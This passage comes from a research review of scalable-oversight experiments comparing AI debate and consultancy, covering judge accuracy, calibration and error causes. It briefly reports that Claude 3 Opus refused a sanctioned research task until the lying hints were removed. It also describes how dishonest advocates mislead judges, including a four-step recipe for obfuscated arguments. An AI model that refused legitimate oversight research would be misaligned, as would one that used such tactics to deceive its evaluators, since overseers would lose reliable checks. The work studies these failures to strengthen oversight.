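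GPT-4 was a poor advocate. It quoted less than half as much new material per round as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates was repeated from its earlier quotations, compared with 3% for human debaters. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got a better performance from GPT-4-Turbo, a newer version. For each speech, the model wrote 16 arguments, and a second copy that could not see the story picked the most convincing. Debates ran for three rounds, and software checked every quotation against the story and marked it verified or unverified. In some sessions the judges asked questions as they went along. In others they only read a finished transcript, for which GPT-4-Turbo had questioned the consultant.

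Khan and colleagues trained 30 paid annotators and kept the 21 who agreed best with one another and explained their verdicts well. In the main test, these judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. They were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after a consultancy. Judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time.

The table applies the formula for the share of the gap closed to all three groups of experiments.

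| Experiment | Help | Without help | With help | Ceiling | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Extracts | 68.0% | 73.3% | 93.5% | 21% |
| | Extracts and arguments | 68.0% | 71.7% | 93.5% | 15% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Arguments added to extracts | 74.8% | 72.8% | 93.5% | −11% |
| | Arguments and rebuttals added to extracts | 74.8% | 72.2% | 93.5% | −14% |
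| Michael and colleagues | Human consultancy | 50% | 74% | 92.5% | 56% |
| | Human debate | 50% | 84% | 92.5% | 80% |
| | AI consultancy | 50% | 80% | 92.5% | 71% |
| | AI debate | 50% | 78% | 92.5% | 66% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI consultancy | 60% | 78% | 89% | 62% |
| | AI debate | 60% | 88% | 89% | 97% |

Several of these reference points are rough. Michael and colleagues never measured unaided accuracy, so the 50% figure is what guessing would give. Their ceiling is based on the ratings of the debaters, who considered the answer marked correct to be arguable in 10% of debates and probably or definitely wrong in 3%. Khan and colleagues measured the 60% on 24 different questions, too few to reliably distinguish it from chance.

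The 97% is certainly too high. It takes as its ceiling the 89% that ordinary readers scored on hard questions, but Khan and colleagues had kept only questions that every untimed reader got right. When they pooled six judges' verdicts on the same question, weighted by confidence, accuracy after debates reached up to 98%. With 98% as the ceiling, debate closed 74% of the gap and consultancy 47%, which is close to the results with human experts.

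### Why the early experiments found no benefit

Michael and colleagues suggest three reasons why they succeeded where Parrish and colleagues had failed. Their judges could not skim the story, so they had to rely on the debaters. The judges could also ask questions. And debaters had more reason to avoid claims that an opponent could expose, because they might always face another rebuttal.

Later results make the last two reasons less convincing. Khan and colleagues' judges did equally well whether they questioned the debaters or just read the transcript. Extra rounds did not help either, at least when the judge was a language model. GPT-4-Turbo judged debates about as accurately after one or two rounds as after six, and weaker models got worse as debates went on. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), model judges were as accurate after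 one turn as after two.

Hiding the story from judges probably matters most, partly because it changes the comparison. Parrish and colleagues compared judges who had arguments and evidence with judges who had the same evidence but no arguments. In the later experiments, judges who heard a debate had evidence from both sides, while the comparison group had evidence from one side or none. Evidence could well help a great deal while arguments add little to it. The 2022 results already pointed that way, since the extracts raised accuracy by five points even for people who had the whole story.

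### Where wrong answers get through

When human consultants had to defend a wrong answer, judges' false acceptance rate was 40%, compared with 16% in debates. Overall accuracy in consultancies was 74%, so if right and wrong assignments were equally common, judges must have accepted about 88% of the right answers.

A dishonest consultant wins mainly by choosing what to leave out. A consultant defending the bounty hunters could quote the line about the displeased masters, point out that bounty hunters want their captives undamaged, and never mention the line about questioning and examining. The judge can ask for evidence against the bounty hunters, but the consultant can reply that the story contains none. An honest consultant would often give the same reply truthfully, so the judge learns very little from it.

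Judges in the study developed some countermeasures. They asked consultants to extend a quotation by a few lines, or to quote from parts of the story that nobody had mentioned yet. They also argued for the other answer and asked the consultant to disprove it. These tactics sometimes worked, but in 52% of the consultancies where the judge chose the wrong answer, the judge never got the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Among Khan and colleagues' judges, the figure was 74%.

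GPT-4 was much less convincing than the students when it defended a wrong answer. Judges were right 87% of the time in those cases, but only 74% of the time when it defended the right answer. When judges caught it in a clumsy lie, they could tell which answer was correct, whereas an honest consultant never gave them so clear a signal.

This advantage for the judge disappears as consultants improve. Khan and colleagues varied how many arguments a model wrote before the most convincing one was picked, and had GPT-4-Turbo judge the results. More persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate, while more persuasive debaters made it more accurate. They argue that the models already argued well for true answers because their training had encouraged honesty, so picking the best of many attempts mostly improved the arguments for false answers. In a debate, the side defending the true answer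 also improves, and it has better material to work with. Human judges showed part of this pattern. They were less accurate after debates between weaker models than after debates between copies of GPT-4-Turbo, and the weaker models were also less persuasive as consultants.

Judges make mistakes in debates for different reasons. Both groups of researchers read every session in which a judge chose wrongly and noted the causes, often more than one per session.

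| What went wrong | Debates, Michael and colleagues | Debates, Khan and colleagues | Consultancies, Michael and colleagues | Consultancies, Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge could not extract the key evidence | – | – | 52% | 74% |
| Honest side used the evidence poorly | 46% | 67% | 20% | 13% |
| Judge overlooked a clear argument or key evidence | 38% | 25% | 20% | 11% |
| Intuition misled the judge | 29% | 5% | 24% | 3% |
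| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | – | 8% | – |
| Honest side did not answer its opponent | 21% | 26% | 0% | – |
| Judge misread the question | 17% | – | 4% | – |
| Question or key was faulty | 13% | – | 4% | – |
| Judge stopped right after changing sides | 8% | – | 4% | – |

A judge who stops after one round gives nobody a chance to expose a lie in the opening statements. A judge who changes sides and immediately stops gives the losing debater no chance to reply to whatever caused the change. These two mistakes account for a third of the errors in Michael and colleagues' debates, and a rule requiring one more round would prevent both. If the extra round had led all of those judges to the right answer, accuracy would have risen from 84% to about 90%. Khan and colleagues fixed the number of rounds at three, so their judges could not stop early.

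The most common problem in both studies was a weak honest debater. The story often contained a sentence that would have settled the question, but the debater failed to quote it or repeated an earlier quotation instead. Better debaters might make this mistake less often, but they would also be better at defending wrong answers. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that some of their success may be due to dishonest debaters who gave up too easily or missed a stronger strategy. Reading the transcripts is a poor way to check this, because they don't include the lies that debaters failed to think of.

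### How far a confident verdict can be trusted

Judges who know when they are unsure can pass difficult cases to someone else. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, the average gap between judges' stated confidence and their accuracy was 11 points after human debates and 17 after human consultancies. In debates, judges were underconfident at confidence levels below about 90% and overconfident above that. When they were at least 95% confident, they were right 88% of the time.

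Overconfidence lowered the judges' scores in consultancies. They averaged −1.24, while a judge who said 50% at the start and left would have scored −1. The penalty for extra rounds lowered the average by at most 0.20. Before that penalty, a judge who was right 74% of the time and always reported 74% confidence would have averaged −0.83. The consultancy judges chose the right answer fairly often, but they were so sure of some wrong ones that their probabilities scored no better than answering 50% every time. The average score after debates was −0.89.

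Khan and colleagues' judges were underconfident after debates, which is safer than being overconfident. They were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were right. The less confident verdicts must therefore have been right about 77% of the time. Discarding them removes about two-thirds of the errors but leaves about a third of the questions to be settled another way. At every confidence threshold, the remaining verdicts were more accurate after debates than after consultancies.

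The two groups may have differed because Khan and colleagues capped judges' confidence at 95% and selected judges partly for the quality of their explanations. The figures come from trained people who had judged many debates, and 75% confidence from a newcomer might mean something else.

### The dispute over ten points

When Michael and colleagues published their results, a critic objected online that the paper's title overstated them. The researchers had compared four settings, and only the difference between human debate and human consultancy was significant (p = 0.04). The critic doubted that this difference would remain significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, and suspected that academic incentives had led the researchers to present a null result as a positive one.

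Julian Michael replied that they had made no such correction because they had planned this comparison as their main test. The sample was small because one human debate takes about two hours of people's time. David Rein, another of the researchers, thought that more careful judges could have avoided many of the errors in debates, but that judges in consultancies had often been outmanoeuvred. He and Michael had made no errors in the 36 human debates they had judged between them, and he guessed that careful judges could reach at least 90% accuracy.

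The critic was right that the evidence was thin. The percentages correspond to 24 wrong verdicts in 154 debates and 25 in 96 consultancies. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from about zero to 21 points, and one more wrong verdict in the debates would have raised p to about 0.06. The researchers also started the consultancies several months after the debates, with a somewhat different mix of people. After allowing for differences between judges, p was 0.0487.

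Rein's 36 debates are only suggestive. A judge with the average accuracy of 84% would get 36 in a row right only about once in 500 attempts, but the two judges singled out here were picked afterwards as the best of the 19 participants, and they had helped design the experiment. Their results show what a very well-prepared judge can do when lacking only access to the story.

Khan and colleagues have since provided better evidence that the difference is real. With other judges and AI debaters, debate again led by ten points, with p = 0.001 when judges read finished transcripts and p = 0.048 when they asked questions. Debate also led in every preliminary experiment that included both methods, and judges of finished debates in those experiments were right 86% to 92% of the time. The lead is now unlikely to be due to chance, but its cause is less clear.

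### What the second advocate adds

A debate differs from a consultancy in two ways. The judge hears a case for each answer, and each advocate attacks the other's case. Researchers can separate the effects of these differences by showing a judge two consultancies, one for each answer, in which neither consultant responds to the other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* includes this comparison, with a model as judge. On the harder questions, accuracy was 56.7% with one consultant, 62.0% with two separate consultants and 65.7% with a debate. On the easier ones, it was 73.5%, 82.2% and 82.5%. Hearing both sides thus accounts for about three-fifths of debate's lead over one consultant on the harder questions and nearly all of it on the easier ones. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025)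 argue from the design alone that it is hardly surprising that hearing both sides beats hearing only the wrong side half of the time.

Much of the remaining benefit seems to come from verified quotations. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge debates that contained only quotations, only arguments, or both. It was least accurate with arguments alone and most accurate with quotations alone. An advocate who can't argue has to find a passage that supports the answer, and the story usually has better passages for the true one. Without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a rival plot, and a judge who has never seen the story could not tell which was real. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mainly on quotations.

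More quotation is not enough by itself, though. Human consultants quoted 402 characters per round, and human debaters quoted 362 between them. Consultancy judges saw more of the story on average than debate judges (5.8% compared with 3.5%) but still made more mistakes, probably because a single person with something to hide had often chosen what they saw.

A useful test would show people both sides' quotations without the arguments and keep the story hidden. Parrish and colleagues had some judges do this in a pilot for the two-turn experiment, but they used the pilot to select judges and set time limits. If people did as well with the quotations alone as with a full debate, the second advocate would help mainly by searching the text for quotations.

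The choice of baseline also makes debate look better, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half of the time and few real advisers are wrong that often. Judges in Michael and colleagues' consultancies accepted 88% of right answers and rejected 60% of wrong ones. If those rates held, a consultant who was right 86% of the time would raise the judges' accuracy to 84%, the same as with debate. In *Open consultancy* (2024), Roger proposes letting the model choose which answer to argue for instead of assigning it one.

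However, a consultant who is wrong half of the time is a fair test for training purposes, because training depends on how much better an advocate scores by defending the truth. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues point out that a judge who always believes a model that chooses its own answer will be highly accurate with today's mostly truthful models, even though the judge provides no oversight. They propose measuring the difference between an advocate's score for the true answer and its score for the false one. If each win scores one point, this is the difference between the advocate's two win rates. It was 48 percentage points for human consultants, who won about 88% of the time with the right answer and 40% with the wrong one, and 68 points for human debaters, who won 84% and 16% of the time. Training a model on either kind of verdict would give it some reason to be truthful, and debate would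 give it a stronger one.

Finally, the judges had no opinions of their own to overcome. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge began with probabilities between 45% and 55%, since few people have views about the events of an obscure story. People do have views about vaccines and new technologies, and debaters on those subjects have no hidden text to quote. Debate improved accuracy there too, though final accuracy was still limited. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), it rose by 7 points on COVID-19 claims, but only to 70%. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), by Carro, Mester and colleagues, it rose by 16 points on little-known technologies, but only to 58%.

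## Debates on science, health and code that the judge does not understand

A quotation can settle a dispute about a story, but it may not help a judge who has never studied the subject in dispute. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates over physics problems, including ones about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one, in front of a human judge. The researchers gave no accuracy figures. They were looking for ways a dishonest debater could win, and they changed the rules when they found one.

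| What the dishonest debater does | Rule that Barnes and Christiano added |
|---|---|
| Avoids precise answers and steers away from weak points | Both debaters list their claims and object to each other's, and the debate continues on a single disputed claim |
| Makes true claims that together suggest something false | The debaters may also argue about which answer the claims support |
| Uses a vague phrase and decides later what it meant | The opponent may question a saved copy of the debater, which does not know how the debate went on |
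| Raises the same question again and again | A debater pays part of the score to choose where the debate goes next |

### Long arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

The rules did not stop one tactic, the obfuscated argument. This is a long argument for a wrong answer in which a few steps are false and neither debater knows which. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong, but can only say that each step has a small chance of being the faulty one. Barnes and Christiano describe how to build such an argument:

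1. Start with the answer you have to defend.
2. Choose a claim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if your answer is wrong. It should sound like something an honest debater would say.
3. Argue that the claim is true and that your answer follows from it.
4. Repeat the procedure many times.

If the answer is wrong, some of these claims will be false, and a debater who is allowed to assume enough false claims can defend almost anything. The debater doesn't have to lie about any particular step, so cross-examination exposes little.

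Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that mathematicians knew to be a product of smaller numbers, although nobody knew which ones. A dishonest debater who has to argue that it has no smaller factors can pick a number X and claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't say which. Anyone who could always tell which claim was false could find a factor by halving the range about a thousand times.

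This example probably wouldn't fool a judge for long, because the honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than showing that they exist. The honest debater has no such explanation for the physics arguments. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied.

A judge can't distrust an argument just for being long, because honest arguments are long too. An expert may see the answer at once from experience, but a layperson needs every step spelled out. The researchers began to write out two honest arguments in full and reached about 30 claims with less than half of the argument done. The debaters' probabilities for a disputed claim were at most about as far apart as 100% and 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater. But if a conclusion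 needs 30 independent steps and the judge is 99% sure of each, the judge should be only 74% sure of the conclusion (0.99³⁰).

Spot checks don't help much either. If one step in a thousand-step argument is false, a judge who checks ten at random finds it 1% of the time. Otherwise the judge sees ten correct steps, just as in an honest argument. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can only verify arguments that are short enough for someone to find a single flaw, or robust enough to survive a few. They think neither kind of argument can justify many important decisions.

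*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a calculation an AI can follow in a few steps may be far too long to write out in steps a person can judge. A debate therefore has to break the problem into parts and examine only some of them, and a dishonest debater can break it up so that nobody knows where the mistake is.

The physics debates are worked examples, so they show that this tactic can defeat a judge but not how often. The researchers hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. They also found the tactic less clearly useful in free-form debates, where a dishonest debater has easier options, such as changing the subject.

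### Judges who could not read the code

In 2024, researchers at New York University tried to measure how well debate works when the judge lacks a skill. They showed non-programmers a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and asked which output the function would produce. For example, a judge might have to decide whether a function that removes repeated letters turns "banana" into "ban" or "bna". The answer depends on whether the function keeps the first or the last copy of each letter, which anyone who can read code could easily see.

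The answer key was reliable because a computer can run the function. The researchers asked GPT-4 for plausible wrong outputs, and language models then argued for the outputs in debates and consultancies. The judges had a search engine but visited fewer than one website per session on average. One reader of the results suggested that judges could have asked both models what to search for.

The researchers ran two pilots. In each, five judges took part in two debates and two consultancies apiece, making ten sessions of each kind on just four questions. All five had worked on Khan and colleagues' reading-comprehension experiments.

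The first pilot used fairly easy functions and GPT-4-Turbo, which argued so poorly for wrong outputs that it couldn't exploit the judges' ignorance. The second used harder functions and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which refused to help whenever the instructions hinted at lying, so the researchers removed those hints. They also gave the models a record of what the program did at each step, and had another copy of Claude doctor the record for the side defending the wrong output. The models still made obvious mistakes, now when defending the right output too.

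The researchers then dropped the project in that form. They had included consultancy partly to test the experiment itself. A single dishonest expert should often be able to fool someone who can't read code, so accuracy in consultancies should have been low. It was high, which meant that the judges weren't facing the kind of adviser the experiment was supposed to simulate. The pilots are therefore weak evidence for or against debate. Ten sessions would have been too few anyway, because 8 right verdicts out of 10 are compatible with a true accuracy from 44% to 97%.

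### Claims about COVID-19 and climate change

Health claims are a harder test because even a wrong claim can have some real evidence behind it. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compares debate with consultancy on disputed claims about COVID-19 and climate change. The COVID-19 experiment used 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block viruses and bacteria less well than surgical masks. The researchers screened 650 people and chose 68 judges, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o argued in three rounds, citing sources the researchers supplied, and judges could ask questions. Judges said whether they thought the claim was true before and after hearing the arguments.

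Across the two topics, judges were 4 to 10 points more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy. On COVID-19, the lead was 15.2 points for judges with mainstream beliefs and 4.7 for sceptics, though the latter was not statistically significant (p = 0.2). These figures compare debate sessions with consultancy sessions, so they do not measure how much debate improved people's judgment. Much of the 15.2-point lead comes from consultancy making mainstream judges less accurate.

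| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate helped both the sceptics of COVID-19 science and the other judges by about seven points. The two groups also started almost level, so the sceptics' general doubts did little to stop them judging specific claims. Someone who believes that masks work may still not know how well cloth masks compare with surgical ones.

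The consultancy results show how judges did when their only adviser was wrong. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports accuracy for each combination of the judge's first answer and the consultant's position. Adding these up gives the shares of right and wrong answers that the judges accepted.

| Judges | Accepted when the consultant was right | Accepted when the consultant was wrong |
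|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 86% | 71% |
| Sceptical | 82% | 53% |
| All | 84% | 63% |

The false acceptance rate of 63% is much higher than the 40% in Michael and colleagues' consultancies about stories. Judges whose consultant argued for the wrong answer were right 61% of the time before the consultancy and 37% after it. Half of those who had started out right switched to the wrong answer. Mainstream judges were easier to mislead than sceptics, perhaps because people who generally trust scientific authority also trust an adviser who cites journal articles, though the experiment didn't test this.

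A second advocate protected people from much of this. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23% of consultancies, compared with 9% of debates. But the consultants were right about half the time. If they had been right 70% of the time and the acceptance rates in the table had held, judges would have been as accurate with consultancy as they were with debate.

The judges' confidence was less useful than their answers. The researchers measured it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and always stating 50% confidence scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Always stating 70% after a debate would have scored about 0.21, so even the debate judges' confidence was a poor guide to which of their answers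 were right.

### Technologies that few people know about

The COVID-19 judges had already heard a great deal about the subject, whereas Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the usual molecules). They wrote ten pairs of statements about each development, each with one true statement and one false one. In a pair about supersonic aircraft, the true statement is that American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market, and the false one is that it supported exploratory research.

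Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people online and divided them among five set-ups. They asked about each person's general beliefs, such as whether supersonic passenger aircraft had ever existed, and balanced the groups so that about half of the people in each held the false belief. People with the false belief tend to choose the false statement, so initial accuracy near 50% results from the design and doesn't show how much the public knows. This design is useful because it leaves room for a debate to correct people or mislead them.

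Each person judged one pair. In the basic debate set-up, the steps were:

1. The judge chose a statement and gave a confidence from 0 to 100.
2. The judge read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns each of at most 100 words.
3. The judge chose again and gave a new confidence.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). In the consultancy set-up, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance.

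Even after the debate, people scored not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages correspond to 38 right answers from 92 people before the debate and 53 after it, and guessing would produce at least 53 about 9% of the time. Some of the 16-point rise may also be luck. The debate group happened to start ten points below the consultancy group, and a group that starts low by chance tends to move back towards 50% even if its members only guess again. The two groups' final scores don't differ significantly.

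The study contains better evidence that the debates helped. Two other groups read debates in the same way before going on to a group discussion, and their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%. Neither rise alone was significant after correction for multiple tests. Across all three groups, about 324 people in total, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%, so about four readers in ten still chose the false statement. Guessing is very unlikely to explain this rise, but a gain of about ten points is probably a better estimate than sixteen.

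Another group read a debate on one pair and then answered a question about a different pair on the same technology. For example, someone who learns from a debate about American policy that supersonic airliners existed should find it easier to believe that a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the second, which was not significantly better than chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carried over, because this group's final accuracy was almost the same as that of people who answered the question they had read about. But the uncertainty in that comparison ranges from 15 points worse to 13 points better, so the experiment can't show whether the benefit carried over.

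Judges' confidence modestly predicted their accuracy. Among people who read a debate on their own question, those who were at least 85% confident afterwards were right 75% of the time, and they made up just over a quarter of the judges. Confidence predicted accuracy much better for Khan and colleagues' judges, who could see verified quotations from a story.

The answer key is another weak point, because the researchers wrote the statements themselves and had no specialists check them. They also didn't measure how well experts would do, so the share of the expertise gap that the debates closed is unknown.

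### Pooling several judges

If one layperson is right slightly more than half of the time, a majority of several should do better. Suppose three people judge independently and each is right with probability a. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

a³ + 3a²(1 − a)

If each judge is right 60% of the time (a = 0.60), a majority of three is right 0.216 + 0.432 = 64.8% of the time. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right 0.064 + 0.288 = 35.2% of the time, so pooling lowers accuracy when the typical judge is more likely to be wrong than right. With seven judges, the figures are 71% and 29%. Pooling also helps only if the judges make different mistakes, because a majority of three people who all believe the same myth is no more accurate than any one of them.

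Carro and colleagues simulated votes by combining answers they had already collected from people who read debates separately. The right answer won 43.1% of these votes before the debate and 62.5% after it. When they weighted each person's answer by that person's confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3% (p = 0.028 for both rises). The weighted vote was the most accurate method they tried with people.

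The formula predicts most of the difference between the groups' gain of nearly 20 points and the smaller gain for individuals. The individual answers behind the votes were right about 47% of the time before the debate and 61% after it. If the groups had three members, as seems likely from the numbers, independent voting would turn those figures into 46% and 66%. Voting pushes accuracy further from 50%, and the debate had moved individual accuracy from just below 50% to above it.

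Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. In one set-up, two to four people talked for up to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, and accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.2%. In another, each person discussed the debate with two AI models that defended opposite statements, and accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not significant.

In a discussion, people who are right may give way because others outnumber them. Carro and colleagues tested this only in panels of AI models, which they had instructed to start from a true or a false general belief. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a model that alone held the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for a model that alone held the wrong answer. In panels of seven identical models, those in the minority gave up right answers 16.5% of the time and wrong answers 8.6% of the time. Requiring a unanimous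 verdict lowered accuracy, which fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion.

The pattern reversed in panels that mixed different models. Models in the minority gave way less often when they were right than when they were wrong, at 18.7% against 25.8% in panels of three and 11.1% against 27.8% in panels of seven. The difference from uniform panels was statistically clear only in panels of seven. People vary more than copies of one model do, so human groups may behave more like the mixed panels, but the study doesn't report how often people in the minority gave way.

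### How model judges compare

Experiments with AI models as judges are cheap enough to cover many more subjects. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested judges on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and graduate-level science. Most of the judges were weaker than the debaters. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every set. But compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped only where the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. Elsewhere, it helped a little or not at all.

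People did somewhat better than this, gaining about seven points over their first answers on COVID-19 and about ten on little-known technologies, probably because models can often answer correctly without a debate. When given no instructions about what to believe, the commercial models that Carro and colleagues tested were right 85% to 93% of the time before reading a debate. Afterwards, GPT-5.2 was five points more accurate, while Claude Sonnet 4 appeared to be six points less accurate, though that drop could be due to chance.

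Kenton and colleagues also let the advocate choose which answer to defend. When the advocate argued alone, a setup called open consultancy, the judge was as easily convinced by wrong choices as by right ones. When an opponent argued against the advocate, the judge was much better at rejecting wrong choices and slightly worse at accepting right ones.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, identified conditions under which a critic helps a weaker judge. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models, by 14 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. Most of the improvement came from the judge accepting wrong solutions less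 often, with a false acceptance rate 7 to 10 points lower. In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the critic's objections without testing them. Rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique gave nearly all of the benefit.

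These conditions are a reasonable guess based on only five pairings. If they also apply to people, a layperson will benefit most from objections that are easy to test, such as an input on which a program visibly fails. An objection about how a virus spreads through cloth is harder to use, because the judge may be unable to check it and have to decide whom to believe. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which extends the work to mathematics, reports that letting a lone consultant argue at length produced far more false agreement than either debate or showing the judge only the answer.

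A debate can also mislead a judge when both sides are wrong. Elasky and Nakasako had two models each write a program and defend it. When neither program worked, the judge's verdicts were right 11% of the time after a debate, compared with 62% when the models didn't respond to each other. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that a judge who watches two confident opponents rebut each other concludes that one of them must be right. The experiments with people on code, COVID-19 and little-known technologies always included a right answer, so they didn't measure how often a layperson would reject both sides.

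## Checking a model that is usually right

Most people who judge AI answers see one answer from a system they know is usually right, and decide whether to accept it without hearing a debate. Zhang and colleagues point out that this is structured like consultancy. Because the model chooses its own answer, this is specifically open consultancy.

In *Open consultancy*, Roger introduced the term for a way of training a model:

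1. The model picks an answer and writes a justification.
2. A judge reads both and states how likely the answer is to be right.
3. That rating becomes the model's reward.

Such training makes justifications as convincing as possible, even for wrong answers. The experiments with people omit the third step and use ordinary models, so their judges face an easier task than Roger had in mind.

A person checking a model's answers should be compared with the deference baseline, which is the score they would get by accepting every answer. For a model that is right 75% of the time, that baseline is 75%. Talking to a model can make a person much more accurate and still leave them below this baseline.

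### People who beat the model they were checking

Bowman and colleagues found that people could beat the baseline. They used an early chat model as the assistant, and the figures below come from four participants per task.

| | Exam questions (MMLU) | Timed stories (QuALITY) |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, with its best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
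| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Vote of four people alone | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |

In the best prompting method, the model wrote out its reasoning 20 times, and the researchers used the version that a second model rated highest. People who talked to the model still scored about ten points higher than this method.

Participants developed ways of cross-examining the assistant. They asked for facts and definitions before asking for an answer, turned each option into a separate true-or-false question, and cleared the conversation between questions so that the assistant would not repeat an earlier mistake.

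These methods could fail even when a participant used them well. One question was which leadership style had produced the most work in a 1939 experiment by the psychologist Kurt Lewin and his colleagues. The correct answer was "authoritarian". A participant asked the assistant about the styles in separate conversations, and it rejected "authoritarian" and spoke well of democratic leadership each time. Its replies were inconsistent about whether authoritarian or hands-off leadership had done worst, which was a warning sign, but the participant chose "democratic".

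### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts of these conversations to see whether cross-examination had helped. On the exam questions, participants sent more messages when they ended up with a wrong answer (5.6 on average) than when they ended up with the right one (4.5; p = 0.013). In a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model, the averages were 5.8 and 3.6. Accuracy was highest when participants didn't consult the assistant at all. On the stories, the length of the conversation made no difference.

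Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants answered the exam questions they knew and deferred to the model on the others. A rough calculation shows how far this would take them. Suppose a person knows the answer to a share k of four-option questions and guesses on the rest. Working alone, the person scores

k + (1 − k)/4

Setting this equal to 57.2% gives k = 0.43. If the person takes the model's answer instead of guessing, and the model is right on 57.2% of those questions too, the score becomes

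0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 = 75.6%

The participants scored 75.4%. They could therefore have beaten the model by ten points or more without judging any of its arguments. This estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that people can tell which answers they know and that the model is just as accurate on the questions they can't answer.

The transcripts can't prove that participants used this strategy, because people probably ask more about hard questions and would get more of those wrong however well they cross-examined the assistant. But the votes in the table provide some further support. Pooling four people's answers to the exam questions added nine points when they worked alone but less than three when they had the assistant. Voting can't correct shared mistakes, so the assistant had probably led several of them to the same wrong answers.

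If the strategy explains the result, the advantage will shrink as models improve. A person who uses the strategy beats the model by k(1 − m), where m is the model's accuracy. With k = 0.43, the advantage is 18 percentage points when the model is right 57% of the time, but only 2 when it is right 95% of the time.

### Questioning a model about law, medicine and Lojban

Recchia and colleagues next chose questions whose answers people were unlikely to know. Their 192 online participants each got four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language with a strict grammar. For the Lojban question, they had to tell a grammatical sentence from a scrambled one. Participants could question GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, for as long as they liked but couldn't look anything up. They knew the model was right most of the time. It had answered exactly three of each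 person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

Participants' accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the model's original answers (p = 0.007 for the difference). The probability they assigned to the model's answer rose from about 53% to 81%.

The model got one of each participant's questions wrong, so there were 192 chances to catch a mistake. The participant's final answer was right in 72 of these cases (37.5%). Given their overall accuracy, participants must have been right on about 82% of the questions that the model got right. So for every 100 questions, they corrected about 9 of the model's 25 wrong answers and rejected about 13 of its 75 right ones.

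Even the figure of 72 overstates the participants' skill. Recchia and colleagues read those conversations and found that in 20 of them the model had argued for the right answer this time. In another 12, participants had learnt nothing useful, had apparently clicked the wrong option by accident, or had got the answer from somewhere else. That leaves 40 cases in which questioning helped, usually because the participant got the model to contradict itself. Questioning therefore exposed about one wrong answer in five. It would probably expose fewer if the model were consistently wrong about something or were good at deceiving people.

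Half of the participants first read two arguments from the model, one for each option. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but their improvement was not significantly larger (p = 0.43). The arguments did help when the model was wrong (p < 0.001), although the researchers had not planned that comparison. Participants who read the arguments moved less towards the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

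The participants who didn't read the arguments had better Brier scores for their stated confidence. They trusted the model more, and the model was usually right. A good Brier score in open consultancy can therefore come from trusting the model rather than distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.
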